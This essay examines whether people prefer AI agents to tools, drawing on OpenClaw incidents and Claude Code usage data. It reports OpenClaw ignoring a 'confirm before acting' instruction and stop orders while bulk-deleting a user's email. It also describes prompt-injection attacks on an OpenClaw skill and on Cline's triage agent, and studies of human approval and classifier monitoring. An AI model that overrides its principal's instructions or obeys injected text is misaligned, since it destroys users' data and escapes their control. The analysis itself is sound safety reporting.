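Companies that sell related services have compared AutoGPT with OpenClaw. Ampere.sh's *OpenClaw vs AutoGPT* describes AutoGPT as an exciting idea that produced loops, crashes, runaway bills and unfinished tasks, and credits OpenClaw with persistent memory and reliable execution. The hosting company IONOS recommends AutoGPT for experiments with clearly defined goals and OpenClaw for everyday tasks that run in the background. Both comparisons imply that AutoGPT's problem in 2023 was its design, but neither company reports running the two programs with the same model. OpenClaw's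 users had far better models than AutoGPT's early users, and the results of mini-SWE-agent suggest that even a very simple loop would have worked much better with them.

### Deleted email and exposed servers

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began bulk-deleting the messages in her inbox. From her phone, she ordered it to stop. It didn't, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

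AutoGPT's approval step was built into the scaffold, but nothing outside the model enforced Yue's instruction. A commenter under the Krebs on Security article made this point and recommended a program that checks each action against fixed rules before the scaffold carries it out. The commenter's company had published such a program.

Other failures came from outsiders. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that anyone on the internet could open. An intruder could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts, and change what the owner saw. Cisco researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge.

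That skill also used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its owner. In January, an attacker used the same technique against Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had an agent sort incoming problem reports, and the attacker filed a report and used its title to instruct the agent to install a package. After exploiting several more flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, so those installations are not evidence of what users prefer.

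Krebs on Security also cites a rule of thumb from Willison, the programmer who compared simple agent loops to a beginner's exercise. A system is open to data theft if it can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out. An assistant that answers email needs all three abilities. One that only drafts replies for its owner to send is much safer because it can't send messages itself, but the owner does more of the work.

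Some organisations decided that the risk was too high. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while local governments in several Chinese technology centres announced support for businesses built on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own product based on it. O'Reilly expected the economics of agents to make widespread adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". His view is close to Gwern's, and Microsoft's change of course fits it. However, a few months of enthusiasm cannot establish that widespread adoption is inevitable.

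### Paying for coding agents

Programmers are the best test of whether people will pay for an agent when they could as easily use a tool, because the companies that sell them coding agents also sell chatbots that can suggest code for them to copy.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the company went public, puts the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion. Unlike GitHub stars, revenue shows that customers found the product worth buying. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code made 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub (a commit is a saved set of changes to a project).

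Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the most detailed account of how people use the agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, according to the paper. In a typical session, a person sends about four prompts, and each sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

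Another model classified each decision in the transcripts as the person's or Claude's. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude also did more per prompt for people who seemed to know more about the task, from about five actions for novices to twelve for experts. This suggests that people did not hand over work only because they could not do it themselves.

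These figures come from Anthropic, which profits when people use its agent, and they rely on a model's interpretation of conversations that researchers could not inspect by hand. They also leave out sessions that ran without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. The study therefore probably understates how much work agents do alone.

### How often people approve or interrupt

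Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, as AutoGPT had. Users could switch this off, so their settings are a fairly direct measure of whether they wanted a tool or an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
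| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the first row as growing trust and the second as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the experienced group contains only people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions. If cautious users gave up earlier, the figures in the first row would rise even if nobody had changed their habits.

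Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Alternatively, users may have had good reason to hold back, because they knew things about their projects that benchmarks don't measure.

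The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. This difference fits Gwern's argument about the burden of human oversight, since approving every step takes longer as tasks grow. Claude made these classifications too, and it could not see whether someone checked the result later.

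### Anthropic's own use

Anthropic reports that its own staff delegate even more. According to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (described in Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*).

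The prospectus does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, a single change or a whole set of changes. Montoro notes that it also does not specify how much of the code went into use without human corrections. The figures come from internal records.

Engineers' productivity can rise much less than AI's share of the code would imply. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Amdahl's law is another reason. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If an agent cut the writing time to zero, the engineer would work only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). The Next Web reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

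Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce this estimate. Leading a piece of work means more than writing the code for it, so the 26% figure is a better measure of delegation than the 90% figure.

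Anthropic says it publishes such measurements so that the public and governments can see how fast AI is developing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace across the industry. A high figure makes that case more urgent, but it also helps the company sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the business plan in the prospectus centers on having AI help build its successors, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

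The staff of a company that makes an agent are a poor sample of users in general, because they get the product early, know it well and have a stake in its success. But the prospectus is good evidence about motives. Bengio predicted in 2023 that competition would push companies to give AI more autonomy, and in the prospectus a leading company told its investors that competition has this effect.

### Marcus's case against agents

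On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted that companies would hype agents all year but that the agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Seven months later, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), he judged that he had been right.

He noted that one of the most enthusiastic AI commentators online could not find a use for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which could operate its own virtual computer. He also cited a test by the company Penrose, in which agents kept a business's accounts for a simulated year and their errors grew over time. On a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that imitates office work, agents failed 70% of some kinds of task. He added that coding agents produced a lot of repetitive code that programmers would later struggle to fix.

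Marcus argued that these failures happen because language models imitate the words people use while doing a task but don't understand the task. In his view, a model can delete a database because it has no concept of what deleting one means. In another essay from 2025, he argued that nobody could build reliable agents without first stopping models from making things up.

Customers had similar complaints. In March, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported that reliability problems plagued Manus, a newly popular Chinese agent. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* finds no equivalent of Claude Code for work other than programming. In one case he cites, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

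These reports are strong evidence about general-purpose agents in 2025, but they hardly bear on the preference claim, which excludes agents this poor. Marcus himself accepts something close to the claim. He expects agents to become "among the biggest time-savers humanity has ever known" and to make trillions of dollars, but he doubts that language models will ever be a good enough basis for them.

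Evidence from the following year partly contradicted him on that point. METR's measurements and the sales of coding agents are hard to reconcile with the view that agents built on language models cannot do valuable work. His exception for narrow uses held up better. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions in Anthropic's sample of its business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But the use of Claude Code was spreading to other work, with writing and data analysis growing from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

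### Where people still want answers

Outside programming, many people still use AI mainly as a tool. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The gap is partly due to the questions, because trying something once is a lower bar than adopting it. Some researchers may also never have considered an agent, so the survey does not show that they chose chatbots over agents.

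In its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that in just over half of chat conversations, people were learning, asking for feedback or working with the model on something, a larger share than in the previous report. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. When someone moves a task from the chatbot to an agent, that task no longer appears in the chat data, which can make the remaining conversations look more tool-like even as agent use grows.

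eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, but automation in this sense does not require an agent. For example, a shop's software can send every customer review to a model and store the summary it returns, without a person taking part or the model choosing any action.

The same problem affects a study that Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes, in which three outside research groups examined roughly 250,000 conversations. More than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude. Someone who asks for a draft contract has delegated a consequential task, but if a lawyer then reads and sends the draft, Claude has acted as a tool.

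### Whether a supervised agent counts

Most people who use coding agents still supervise them, and both sides can claim this as support. Someone who expected tools to remain the norm can point out that people make most of the planning decisions and are involved in most agent actions. Someone who expected tools to become agents can reply that people also check the work of contractors they hire, and that a supervised agent still does the work itself instead of only explaining how to do it.

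A programmer uses Claude Code as an agent when they agree to a plan and let it carry the plan out, and as a tool when they read and approve every command. Whether users chose agents therefore depends on whether they keep the approval step when they have a good agent and are free to drop it, not on supervision alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that many users had stopped approving each action before the company changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Those who still saw permission requests approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of plans. Users evidently wanted a say in what the agent was going to do but had little interest in authorising each command.

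The safety case for tools depends on whether users catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

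Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

A rough calculation shows why people find approvals a poor use of their time. Suppose each approval takes five seconds and one command in a thousand is dangerous. Approving a thousand commands takes 83 minutes, which costs about $56 if the person earns $40 an hour. If the person catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, preventing one costs about $410 on average. The approvals pay for themselves only if the average dangerous command would do more than $410 of damage. This is Yudkowsky's 2012 test of whether a person's advice is worth the interruption.

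Anthropic has an interest in these results, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they might have read more carefully on a real project. But Willison, who does not work for the company, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He points out that auto mode still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through, and worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

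Supervision has continued without the approval step. Claude Code stops to ask its user questions more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches. AutoGPT's prompt had ruled out such questions, so the agents people adopted in 2026 were less autonomous in this respect than AutoGPT in its continuous mode, which made them more useful.

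These habits are the best evidence so far for the preference claim, though mainly for programming. Programmers can easily check an agent's work by running tests, and they can usually undo its mistakes. In fields where a mistake does serious damage or is hard to notice, the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks can still favour a tool. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

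Future data from Claude Code will be harder to interpret because auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Before then, users had to change a setting to make the tool work as an agent, which showed that they preferred it that way. Users who now run it in auto mode may simply not have changed the default.
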